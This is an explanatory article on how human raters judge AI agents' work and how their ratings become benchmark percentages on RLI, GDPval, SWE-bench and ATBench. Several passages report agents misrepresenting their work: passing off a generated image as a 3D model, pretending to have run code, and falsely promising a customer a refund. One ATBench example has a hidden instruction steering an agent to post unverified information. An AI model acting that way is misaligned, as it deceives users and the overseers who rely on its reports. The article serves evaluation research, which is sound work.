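# How human ratings of AI agents are collected, checked and turned into performance claims

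## Ratings, raters and the route from a judgement to a score

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, using a browser or editing files. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Each run leaves a record of the agent's actions, which papers also call a trajectory, an episode or a trace. Many runs also produce a deliverable, which is a finished piece of work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a code change.

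For some tasks, a program can check whether the agent succeeded. If the agent had to repair a piece of software, the evaluator runs the software's tests. There is no such test for a logo, an advertising video or a bathroom plan, and a glance at the result can mislead. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update published in July 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, describes an example. The brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but the picture came from an image generator. It should have shown the agent's 3D model, which was a crude, untextured shape, and somebody had to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

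A rater is a person who judges a run or a deliverable. A rating is either a score, which is a number on a scale, or a label, which is a named category such as "success" or "policy violation". Many evaluators also ask raters for a written justification of a sentence or two.

An airline's fare rules might forbid cancelling its cheapest tickets. If a customer with such a ticket asks the airline's AI agent to cancel it, the agent should leave the booking in place. A program can check afterwards whether the booking is still in the database, which catches any agent that cancelled it. But an agent that kept the booking and told the customer a refund was on its way would also pass. A rater who reads the whole record might label that run "failure", give it 2 out of 5 for its handling of the customer, and write, "Kept the booking but promised a refund the rules exclude." Another rater, looking mainly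 at the booking, might label it "success". If a third person reviews the case and settles on "failure", that becomes the reference label. The evaluator treats this final label as correct when computing the agent's score or testing an automated grader, which is an AI model that rates runs in place of a person.

Ratings are reliable if repeated ratings of the same run agree, and valid if they measure what the evaluator claims they measure. Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity, and reliable ratings can still be invalid. For example, if ten raters are asked whether an airline customer got what they asked for, all ten will fail an agent that rightly refused a request the fare rules forbid. These ratings are reliable, but they are not a valid measure of how well the agent did its job, because they reward agents for breaking the rules.

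### From twenty runs to one percentage

In a hypothetical set of twenty runs of the booking task, the agent cancels the booking in six and keeps it in fourteen, but falsely promises a refund in four of those fourteen. That leaves ten runs with neither error. The percentage the evaluator publishes depends on a series of steps, each of which can change it.

1. The evaluator writes the question. "Did the customer get what they asked for?" gives 30%, "Did the booking stand?" gives 70%, and "Did the agent keep to the rules and tell the customer the truth?" gives 50%.
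2. The evaluator chooses the raters and what to show them. People who see only the final state of the booking cannot notice the false promises, however good the question.
3. The raters inspect the runs and record their ratings. A hurried rater who skims the records will mostly err in one direction, because an overlooked fault turns a failure into a success.
4. The evaluator measures how far the raters agree. If one rater notices the four false promises and the other misses them, the two agree on 16 runs out of 20. That is 80%, which sounds respectable, yet one rater's score for the agent is 50% and the other's is 70%.
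5. Somebody turns several ratings into one label. A rule that passes a run when either rater passes it gives 70%, and a rule that requires both gives 50%.
6. The evaluator excludes runs. Drop two failures because the booking site was slow that day, and 10 out of 20 becomes 10 out of 18, or 56%.
7. Somebody stores and exports the ratings. A run that nobody rated turns into a failure if the analysis script reads an empty cell as zero.
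8. The evaluator computes the score and its uncertainty. Ten successes in twenty runs make 50%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true success rates that fit such a result) stretches from about 30% to 70%.

An evaluator can do all of this in good faith, because most of these choices have a decent argument on either side. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which option the evaluator chose.

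### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a large evaluation that relies on human ratings throughout. It was built by a team at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The team recruited 358 freelancers on the freelance marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some work from other sources, discarded anything incomplete or unsuitable, and kept 240 projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable that a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole collection cost $143,991. Ten projects are public, and the other 230 are kept private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

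An agent receives the brief and the input files. Three raters then independently compare its deliverable with the professional's and judge whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides whether the project passes. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

That share depends on which projects are in the set. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to a client or belonging to a team, which presumably spares the agents some hard cases. They also left out content writing and related categories, reasoning that AI systems could already do many of those projects, so including them would reveal little. That is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but the exclusions make the automation rate a poor estimate of the share of all freelance work that agents can do. Leaving out content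 writing, at least, biases the estimate downward.

In October 2025, the agent Manus had the highest automation rate, 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed with 5 projects each. Scale AI's public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ranks agents on differences as small as one project and gives no confidence interval for the automation rate.

By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's model Fable 5. Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, had 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had 6.3%; the best result before that round was 4.17%. People rated all of these, and the Center for AI Safety says Scale's research arm runs the ratings. The agents' working conditions had also changed considerably. In the 2025 round, they cost $2.34 per project on average and never more than $30. In July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which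 costs more to run. A second agent also criticised each deliverable and sent it back for revision. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better equipment, which hardly matters for judging what agents can now do but matters quite a lot for judging how fast the models themselves are improving.

Missing data also affected the score for Fable 5. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the score was initially 16.1%, based on only 218 of the 240 projects because export controls had interrupted the evaluation. That score corresponds to 35 successes, and counting the 22 missing projects as failures would lower it to 14.6%. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of all 240. Fable 5 led the field on any of these counts, but a difference of 1.5 percentage points could decide the ranking between two closer competitors.

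A much larger jump came in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its new model, reported 41.3% for that model, against 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The page does not name the raters who judged these deliverables and refers readers to the model's system card for its methods. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the result a "large and important gain", does not name them either (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

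All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99, 51, 50 and 43), and two of them would not fit a total of 230. A random percentage with one decimal fits 240 only about one time in four, so four fits are unlikely to be luck. The agents therefore seem to have attempted the full set. Most of it is private, so this would have required the cooperation of the people who keep it. Since Scale runs the human ratings for RLI, its raters are the most likely source of the scores. This is an inference, and it matters whether people or an automated judge rated the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of its projects, while human raters had passed 6.25%. The 41.3% is comparable with the earlier scores only if people produced it under the same rules.

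### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more conventional office work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied the tasks, and a typical task takes one of them about seven hours. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the scores refer to this open set.

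The raters work in the occupation concerned. They see the request, the reference files and two or more deliverables, and they rank the deliverables without being told which came from the professional and which from the AI. The blinding was slightly imperfect, since Grok, for example, occasionally mentioned its own name. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so scoring a single model takes roughly two thousand hours of expert time, which is why people keep looking for a cheaper grader. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one but do not consider it a full substitute for the experts.

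The best model in that first round, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that the experts judged better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases. That figure includes ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, distinguishes wins from wins plus ties and shows wins alone by default, so the same ratings can appear as two quite different percentages.

GDPval's 47.6% and RLI's 2.5% date from within a few months of each other, and both are the share of cases in which an AI's work was at least as good as a professional's. The gap comes from differences in tasks and raters, so "as good as a professional" is hard to interpret without knowing both. GDPval's tasks are shorter and fully specified, and many end in a document or a spreadsheet. RLI has more design, video and 3D work, where the agents of 2025 often delivered corrupt or half-finished files. RLI's raters, unlike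 GDPval's, also know which deliverable is the professional's.

The 47.6% is now out of date, and the newest models have no simple equivalent. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) has adapted the dataset into GDPval-AA, which uses Elo points, a system from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Sol's deliverable would therefore win roughly 56% of their direct comparisons. These points rank agents against each other and do not measure how often an agent matches a professional, so they cannot be compared with the 47.6%. Mowshowitz writes only that "a judge evaluates the deliverable", without specifying whether the judge is a person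 or a model.

Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still ranks ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5 on RLI. Both evaluations use professional work, but they rank the two models in opposite order.

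## Deciding what raters are asked to judge, and on what scale

A rating scheme consists of the question, the scale or categories, and the written rules that raters apply. An evaluator has to settle the scheme first, and mistakes in it are hard to repair because more raters and better statistics can make the answer more precise but can't correct a badly chosen question.

### Result or process

Judging a result is usually much quicker than reading a long record of an agent's steps, and the result is usually what a client pays for. Raters who see only the result also cannot penalise an agent for working in an unusual but harmless way. RLI and GDPval both have raters judge only the result.

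But raters who judge only the result can miss bad conduct. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul et al., 2026) describes agents that read an answer off a caption instead of analysing the picture, relied on memory for facts they should have looked up, or pretended to have run code. An agent that gets a correct answer this way may not do so again. The paper proposes a checklist of yes/no questions about the steps each task requires. The agent's compliance score is the share of questions answered "yes", and the evaluator can give risky steps more weight.

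In one of their examples, the agent had to add up the points won by all Formula One drivers over 28 in one race. The checklist had twelve questions, such as whether the agent looked up the race calendar, named the right drivers and used code for the final sum. An AI model answered these questions, though a person could too. An agent running on GPT-4.1 gave the correct total but did the sum without code, and scored 84 out of 100. One running on GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake in selecting the drivers and gave the wrong total, but scored 97.

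A process score therefore cannot replace a result score, and it depends heavily on how the questions are weighted. Each agent seems to have missed one question out of twelve, so with equal weights both would have scored 92. The weights used deducted about five times as many points for skipping the code as for naming the wrong drivers, which few users would want.

Reading the whole record is worth the extra hours when an agent's actions matter apart from the result, for example when it spends money, handles private data or makes promises to customers. Raters should then label the process separately, because a single label for both doesn't show whether a run failed because of its result or because of how the agent produced it.

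### One verdict or several

A single overall verdict is quick to give and easy to report. But it leaves each rater to decide how to weigh accuracy against presentation, and different users would weigh them differently. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original GDPval round, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that it excelled mainly at formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A firm that reformats everything anyway might well prefer GPT-5. The overall ranking doesn't show this difference, which was found only because the experts had also written down their reasons.

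Separate axes make such differences visible, but researchers still have to combine the ratings. When Mazeika and colleagues compare two agents on the same RLI project, their raters answer two questions: which deliverable is closer to one that a client would accept, and which has the higher overall quality. If both agents have completed the project, the answer about quality decides the comparison. Otherwise, the answer about acceptability does. This is a sensible rule, since good work on half of a floor plan doesn't make up for the missing half.

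Rating more axes also takes more time, and raters do not always judge each one separately. A rater who is impressed by how a report looks tends to rate its accuracy higher too, which psychologists call the halo effect. If two axes nearly always receive the same score in a trial, the evaluator can probably drop one.

### Rubric or overall judgement

A rubric is a list of specific items that a rater checks one by one. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for RLI and gave them up, because a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. They saw this especially in design, where a logo, for example, can have the right name, colours and file format and still be ugly, because much of what matters is hard to specify.

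RLI's raters instead make an overall judgement, as reviewers do with papers and grant applications. They study the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable, then open the agent's files until they are confident of a verdict, and write a justification. This is faster than working through a long list, because a rater can stop on finding a decisive failure, such as a video that should last eight minutes but lasts eight seconds. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, and raters were asked to spend no more than 20.

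That was probably enough time in 2025, when many failures were obvious. It looks short for judging good work, because the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and a fault like the crude 3D model behind an attractive bathroom picture is easy to miss. Mazeika and colleagues expect raters to agree less as deliverables become more complex, and suggest longer evaluations and more experienced raters.

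The written justifications provide some of the information a rubric would have recorded. Using those from roughly 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. Some deliverables fell into more than one category.

Rubrics have advantages, though. Two raters with the same list check the same things, each failed item shows what was wrong, and an outsider can repeat the check. A rubric also lets experts set the standard once, before anyone has seen the agents' work. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, describes a benchmark built this way. The AI company Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers, the people who look after open-source software projects, to write criteria for whether a project should accept an agent's code. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed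 13.4% of the hardest tasks. Hyrax concludes that maintainers would reject the other 86.6%. But those attempts failed criteria that maintainers had written in advance, and a maintainer who read the code might forgive some of the faults.

An evaluator can also combine a checklist with an overall judgement. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), GDPval's experts used detailed rubrics when deciding which deliverable was better, so the rubrics guided their judgement without replacing it. For most agent work, it seems best to give raters a short list of things they can simply check, such as whether the files open and every requested part is there, and then ask one overall question.

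### An absolute standard or a comparison

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to judge one on its own, but a comparison doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's deliverables were when they had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts preferred GPT-5's version. The rest, nearly half, were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the professional's was stronger.

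GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in about 39% of comparisons. If the shares above hold for all of its losses, roughly 82% of its deliverables were usable. Neither percentage is wrong, but readers would get a very different impression of GPT-5 from hearing that 39% of its deliverables were at least as good as an expert's than from hearing that 82% were good enough to use.

RLI combines a comparison with an absolute standard. Its raters adopt the perspective of a "reasonable client", so that they judge how the work would go down in a professional setting rather than whether they personally like it, and they choose one of three points:

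1. The agent's deliverable does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse, so that a reasonable client would turn it down.
2. It satisfies the brief equally well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same holds as for 2, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

Points 2 and 3 count towards the automation rate. A deliverable that is slightly worse than the professional's, but that the client would still accept, fits neither 1 nor 2. GDPval's "acceptable but subpar" deliverables suggest that such cases could become common as agents improve. If raters give them a 1, the automation rate measures how often agents match professionals, and if they give them a 2, it measures how often agents are good enough. Asking separately whether the client would accept the deliverable and whether it is as good as the professional's would avoid the problem.

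### Two, three or five points

On a two-point scale, raters need to apply only one boundary, and the score is the share of successes. However, an empty folder and a nearly perfect animation receive the same label. This loss of detail matters most when agents are very weak or very strong, because almost every run then gets the same label. In 2025, six agents scored between 0.8% and 2.5% on RLI, and Mazeika and colleagues used direct comparisons between agents to tell them apart.

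A third point on the scale can record something useful, as RLI's "better than the professional" does, but raters can also use it for cases they find difficult to judge. In RLI's comparisons between agents, two raters gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time, but they preferred opposite deliverables in just 5.9% of cases. Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether the two deliverables were equal.

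A five-point scale can capture more detail than a shorter one, but only if raters know what each point means. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three graduate students to rate how realistic some agent runs were, from 1 to 5. The scale defined 1 as clearly unrealistic, 3 as uncertain or mixed, and 5 as realistic. It did not define 2 or 4, and a 3 could mean either that the run was half realistic or that the rater could not tell.

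The evaluator must also decide how to summarise the scores. An evaluator who sets the cut-off for success after seeing the scores can choose which agent comes out ahead. Suppose agent A scores 4 on all ten of its runs, while agent B scores 5 on eight and 1 on two. B has the higher average, 4.2 against 4.0. If a score of 4 or more counts as success, A succeeds on 100% of its runs and B on 80%. If only a 5 counts, A succeeds on none and B still succeeds on 80%.

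### Where the ties go

A comparison that allows ties produces three numbers (wins, ties and losses), but headlines usually give only one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports a GDPval score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. Both figures count ties as successes. An appendix also gives the clear wins, so readers can calculate the ties and losses by subtraction.

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Ties | Losses |
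|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% |

The headline rate, which counts both wins and ties, rose by 32.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Clear wins rose by only 14.3 points, so ties account for more than half of the improvement. Perhaps the experts found it harder to tell which deliverable was better as the AI's work got closer to the professional's. The raters or their instructions may also have changed between the two rounds. We can't tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right.

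Counting ties together with wins also narrows the gap between the two versions of GPT-5.2. The more expensive Pro version leads by 10.2 points on clear wins and by 3.2 points on wins or ties.

OpenAI lists a third result under "no ties", with 37.1% for GPT-5, 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 67.6% for GPT-5.2 Pro. It does not define the term, but the wording suggests that the experts had to pick a winner. Each result is within a percentage point of the one obtained by counting each tie as half a success.

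A tie supports the claim that an agent's work could replace a professional's, which is why RLI counts it as a success, but it does not support the claim that the agent outperforms professionals. GPT-5.2 Thinking won more often than it lost, so OpenAI's statement that it "outperforms industry professionals" on these tasks is defensible, although it clearly won slightly under half of the comparisons. Later headline figures still used the more generous count, which combines wins and ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 on that measure. Clear wins could have fallen even though the combined figure rose by 1.9 points, so evaluators should publish wins, ties and losses separately.

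### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

Even a yes-or-no judgment of success depends on whose standard is used. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and succeeds if the patch passes a set of tests. The projects' maintainers also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the code working.

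METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, has compared the two standards twice. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) covered 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. Agents often wrote code that worked but that a project could not use as it stood. In the larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 problems. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without being told who had written it. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the agents' patches to be accepted.

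The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks, the problems were old, and maintainers differ in taste. Most of the objections seem to have been small, since the maintainers judged about 85% of these patches to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the test scores were 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted maintainer scores and 34.9 points above the unadjusted ones. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

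The adjustment is reasonable but shaky. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high. The baseline comes from 32 acceptances out of 47, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The model that scored 34% would get an adjusted score of 63% with the lowest baseline and 43% with the highest. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

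METR then repeated the analysis, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Under this more lenient standard, the unadjusted gap for the same patches shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. The individual reviewer probably matters as well. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for the project scikit-learn and 43.1 for pytest, but pytest had only one maintainer in the study, so we can't tell whether the project or that maintainer was stricter.

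A SWE-bench score of 60% did not mean that a project could accept 60% of the agent's patches. The agents may still be capable of writing acceptable code. They had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a patch after feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Labels for what went wrong

Developers learn little from a verdict of "failure", so evaluators often ask raters for a reason as well. METR's maintainers chose between three reasons: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Li and colleagues use a much more detailed scheme in ATBench, a collection of 1,000 agent runs that AI models generated for testing automated graders. About half of the runs contain unsafe behaviour, and each of these has three labels: the source of the risk (8 categories), the failure mode, meaning what the agent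 did wrong (14 categories), and the resulting harm (10 categories). If several categories fit, the rater picks the one most central to the chain of causes.

Three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs. They matched the final label for risk source in 82 to 86% of runs, for harm in 80 to 88%, and for failure mode in only 60 to 72%.

One run in ATBench suggests why. A hidden instruction leads the agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel. The agent deviates from the procedure, fails to validate a tool's output, and spreads unverified information. The scheme has a category for each of these failures, and a careful rater could defend choosing any of the three.

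Li and colleagues also had five reviewers check the proposed labels for the whole collection. The reviewers changed the verdict of safe or unsafe in 5 of 1,000 runs, but made 165 corrections to the finer labels. They changed the failure mode in about 13% of the unsafe runs, whereas the students, who started from scratch, differed from the final label in about a third. Some of those differences may be the students' mistakes. People probably also accept some proposed labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

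Evaluators can therefore report that a run was unsafe with more confidence than they can report why. Another competent rater might dispute one in three of the labels behind a chart of an agent's most common failure modes. Merging the categories that raters confuse, or allowing two labels per run, would make the chart less detailed but more trustworthy.

### Labels for where it went wrong

Some researchers ask raters to identify the exact step at which a run failed. Traverse, for instance, contains several thousand failed runs, each labeled with its earliest wrong step. Developers would like to use such labels to decide where an agent should restart. However, raters read the record in hindsight and cannot see what the agent would have done next had random events gone slightly differently.

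Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to check. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, rebuilt the exact state of the computer after a given step, and let the same agent continue from there, typically between 8 and 32 times. The share of successful continuations estimates V(h_t), the agent's chance of success given everything up to step t. The damage done at step t is then

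V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t).

In one run, 9 of 32 continuations started just before step 6 succeeded, and none of the 32 started just after it did. The step lowered the agent's success rate by about 28 percentage points. It was an ordinary file search that happened to lead the agent to the wrong part of the code.

Four AI judges supplied most of the labels. In the main experiment, with 47 failed runs, Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success before and after each of 95 steps that the judges had marked. The chance did not fall at 64 of those steps.

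One person with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the same failed runs and marked a step in 23 of them. In 18, the marked step came after the largest drop in the chance of success. In 10 of those 18, the chance was almost certainly below 15% already. Shen and colleagues also directly measured the chance of success at ten of the marked steps, and it did not fall at five of them. A reader apparently notices a mistake when the agent acts on it, often some time after the agent has adopted the wrong idea.

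These numbers come from one human rater and one kind of task, so they are only a first indication. A more basic problem is that many failures have no decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. In a simulation by Shen and colleagues, even a search with 276 restarts per run located the largest drop exactly only 28% of the time. An evaluator who wants a step label should ask for "the first mistake you can see", accept a range of steps, and let raters answer that no single step was decisive.

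### Rewriting one question

Suppose an agent has to find three hotels under €150 a night within one kilometre of a conference centre, and list them in a spreadsheet with links. An evaluator has two raters and 20 such spreadsheets for different cities.

The first draft of the question is "How well did the agent do, from 1 to 5?" One rater gives a 4 to a neat spreadsheet of three hotels, one of which is too expensive. The other gives it a 2 because a third of the list is wrong. Both scores are allowed because the raters have no rules for scoring.

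The second draft reads, "Does the spreadsheet meet the request? Yes or no." Both raters now look at the same thing. Of the 20 spreadsheets, nine pass and five fail on any reading, which leaves six in dispute. Three include a hotel that is within a kilometre in a straight line but further on foot. Two include a hotel that costs more than €150 once the city tax is added. One has a link that worked during the run but has since gone dead. A lenient rater passes 15 spreadsheets (75%) and a strict one passes 9 (45%).

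The third draft settles these points and a few others that came up in the trial:

> Does the spreadsheet list at least three hotels that each meet all of these conditions? The walking route to the conference centre must be no longer than 1 km. At the time of the run, the price per night, including all taxes and fees, must have been under €150, and the link must have opened the hotel's own page or its booking page. Use the saved map and the screenshots from the run. Ignore formatting and any extra hotels. Answer "yes" or "no", or answer "cannot tell" if a screenshot is missing. A separate question covers how the agent carried out the search.

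The three spreadsheets with the long walk and the two with the city tax now fail, and the one with the dead link passes. Both raters pass 10 of the 20 spreadsheets, or 50%. If the evaluator had chosen the straight-line distance instead, the raters would have agreed just as well, but on a pass rate of 65%.

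## Choosing raters and collecting their judgements

Almost anyone could answer the final version of the hotel question, given the saved map and the screenshots. Most agent work is harder to judge. Take a shop owner who wants to open a café and asks an agent to summarise the lease. The agent returns two tidy pages with four faults:

- It counts the notice period for leaving early from the wrong date.
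- It leaves out repairs, which the owner had asked about.
- It gives the old rent, because it never opened the second file, an amendment to the lease.
- It doesn't mention a ban on roasting coffee, and the owner plans to roast on the premises.

### What different raters notice

A property lawyer would probably catch the wrong date. A trained generalist, who has learned the rating rules but not the profession, would see from the request that the summary leaves out repairs. A graduate student who studies AI agents is used to reading their records and might notice that this agent opened only one file. Only the owner knows about the roasting, but she asked for a summary because she did not want to read the lease, so she could easily miss the wrong date and the old rent and be delighted with the result.

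Experts are expensive, and each can judge only a narrow range of work. RLI's projects fall into 23 categories of freelance work, and a professional animator is a layperson when judging a floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues use both trained workers and subject experts. One RLI project asks for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. The Center for AI Safety considers Fable 5's version much better than earlier attempts, but still unprofessional on closer examination, because the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded. A jeweller would presumably notice this flaw at once, but many other people would miss it.

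Programmers can likewise see faults that tests miss, as METR's two comparisons showed. In the smaller one, *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but METR's staff found that none of the code they read was ready to use without changes. The sample was small (the confidence interval for the 38% is 19% to 57%), but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

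Generalist raters may add little to an automated grader. RAND, an American research institute, found that an AI model with a single rubric matched or beat the accuracy of non-expert human graders in several cases, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. This weakens the case for paying people without relevant expertise to apply a rubric to a text. The finding matters less where the rater has to operate software. The Center for AI Safety attributes its automated judge's inflated pass rates to the judge's inability to reliably open a 3D project and inspect the geometry.

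Evaluators can recruit practising workers as raters in large numbers. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output from workers in the relevant jobs. The ratings covered over 3,000 tasks, with between five and six ratings per task on average.

An evaluator with a limited budget can divide the work between different kinds of rater. Generalists can check that the lease summary has every part the owner asked for, and the lawyers, whose time costs more, can then check that those parts are correct.

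### From recruitment to the last rating

Suppose two agents, A and B, each summarise the same 100 leases. A lawyer needs about half an hour for each of the 200 summaries.

The evaluator starts by recruiting lawyers who have recently handled leases, and preferably pays them by the hour, because paying per summary rewards them for reading less.

A qualifying test then checks whether the recruits can do this particular job, which a good CV does not guarantee. The test might use summaries containing ten planted faults and require recruits to find at least eight. A lawyer who notices 90% of such faults passes 93% of the time, and one who notices 60% still passes 17% of the time, so a short test keeps out most weak raters but not all. The test should also include some faultless summaries, because otherwise a lawyer who objects to everything gets full marks.

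The lawyers then practise by rating the same few summaries separately, comparing their answers, and discussing the differences until they apply the rules in the same way. These summaries should not count towards the agents' scores, because the lawyers have influenced each other's ratings of them.

In a pilot, the lawyers rate perhaps 20 more summaries under real conditions. The hotel question needed a third draft because a trial exposed gaps in the second, and the lease question will probably have gaps too. A pilot also shows how long a rating takes. If the evaluator changes the rules afterwards, they have to ask the lawyers to rate the pilot summaries again or leave those summaries out.

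The evaluator then assigns summaries to raters at random. Suppose the two agents are equally good, but one lawyer passes 40% of their work and another passes 60%. If the strict lawyer rates all of A's summaries and the lenient one rates all of B's, B appears 20 points better. If each lawyer rates a random half of each agent's summaries, both agents should score around 50%. The order should also be random, so that raters don't always judge the same agent when they are tired. Having one lawyer rate both agents' summaries of the same lease removes the difference in strictness altogether and saves reading time, although a poor first summary may make the second look better.

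Some summaries need more than one rater so that the evaluator can measure agreement. Rating each of the 200 summaries once takes 100 hours. A second rating for a random quarter of them adds 25 hours, and three ratings for every summary, the number used in RLI, would take 300 hours in total. The best split of hours between extra ratings and more leases depends on how much the raters disagree and how much the leases differ.

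Finally, raters' standards change over time. Raters may become more lenient as they get used to a common fault, or stricter once they have learned where to look for it. The evaluator can check for this by mixing the same ten summaries into the first and last weeks' work. A lawyer who passes six of them at first and eight later may have become more lenient, but a difference of two could also be ordinary inconsistency, so the evaluator should look at all the raters together before concluding that standards have changed.

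Drift is a bigger problem for a benchmark that runs for years. If the raters of 2026 were more lenient than those of 2025, the agents would seem to improve faster than they did. Mixing a few old deliverables into each new batch, without telling the raters which are old, would reveal this with little extra work.

### GDPval's raters and their blindfold

OpenAI followed many of these steps for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues required the experts who wrote the tasks to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and a record of promotion and management responsibility. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI recruited additional people from the same occupations to grade the deliverables. These graders probably met similar conditions, but the task writers' average of 14 years' experience may not apply to them.

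Each comparison took a grader over an hour on average, partly because the grader had to study up to 17 reference files and write a detailed justification.

GDPval collects three attempts at each task and has three graders judge each one, which helps separate variation in the model's work from variation among graders. If all three graders prefer the first two attempts to the professional's work and reject the third, the model is inconsistent. If the graders split two to one on every attempt, either the graders differ or the attempts are about as good as the professional's work. Nine graders judging a single attempt would show only how much graders differ. If each of nine attempts had one grader, it would be impossible to tell whether the variation came from the model or the graders. Collecting nine judgements per task limits the number of tasks. GDPval has only five per occupation, so it supports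 a claim about office work in general far better than a claim about one occupation, such as accounting.

To blind the graders, OpenAI removed the models' names from the files, but it didn't change the style or content of the deliverables, and the style gave some of them away. Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Stray black squares were probably another clue, since people rarely produce them. They appeared in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated until OpenAI changed the prompt.

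An evaluator can remove a name from a file without affecting its quality. Em dashes are mostly just a clue to the author, but black squares are also a real fault, for which a grader should mark the work down. It isn't obvious whether such clues raise or lower ratings, because some professionals distrust anything written by an AI, while others are impressed that the AI works at all.

Asking graders to guess the author after each verdict would show how often the blinding fails, but not how much this affects the verdicts, because graders can also recognize an AI by its bad work. Even fair graders would therefore prefer the professional more often when they guessed correctly. A better test is to have an editor remove the dashes and first-person phrases from a random half of the AI's deliverables, changing nothing else. If the edited half wins clearly more often, the graders were probably reacting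 to who they thought the author was.

### Eleven minutes for a bathroom

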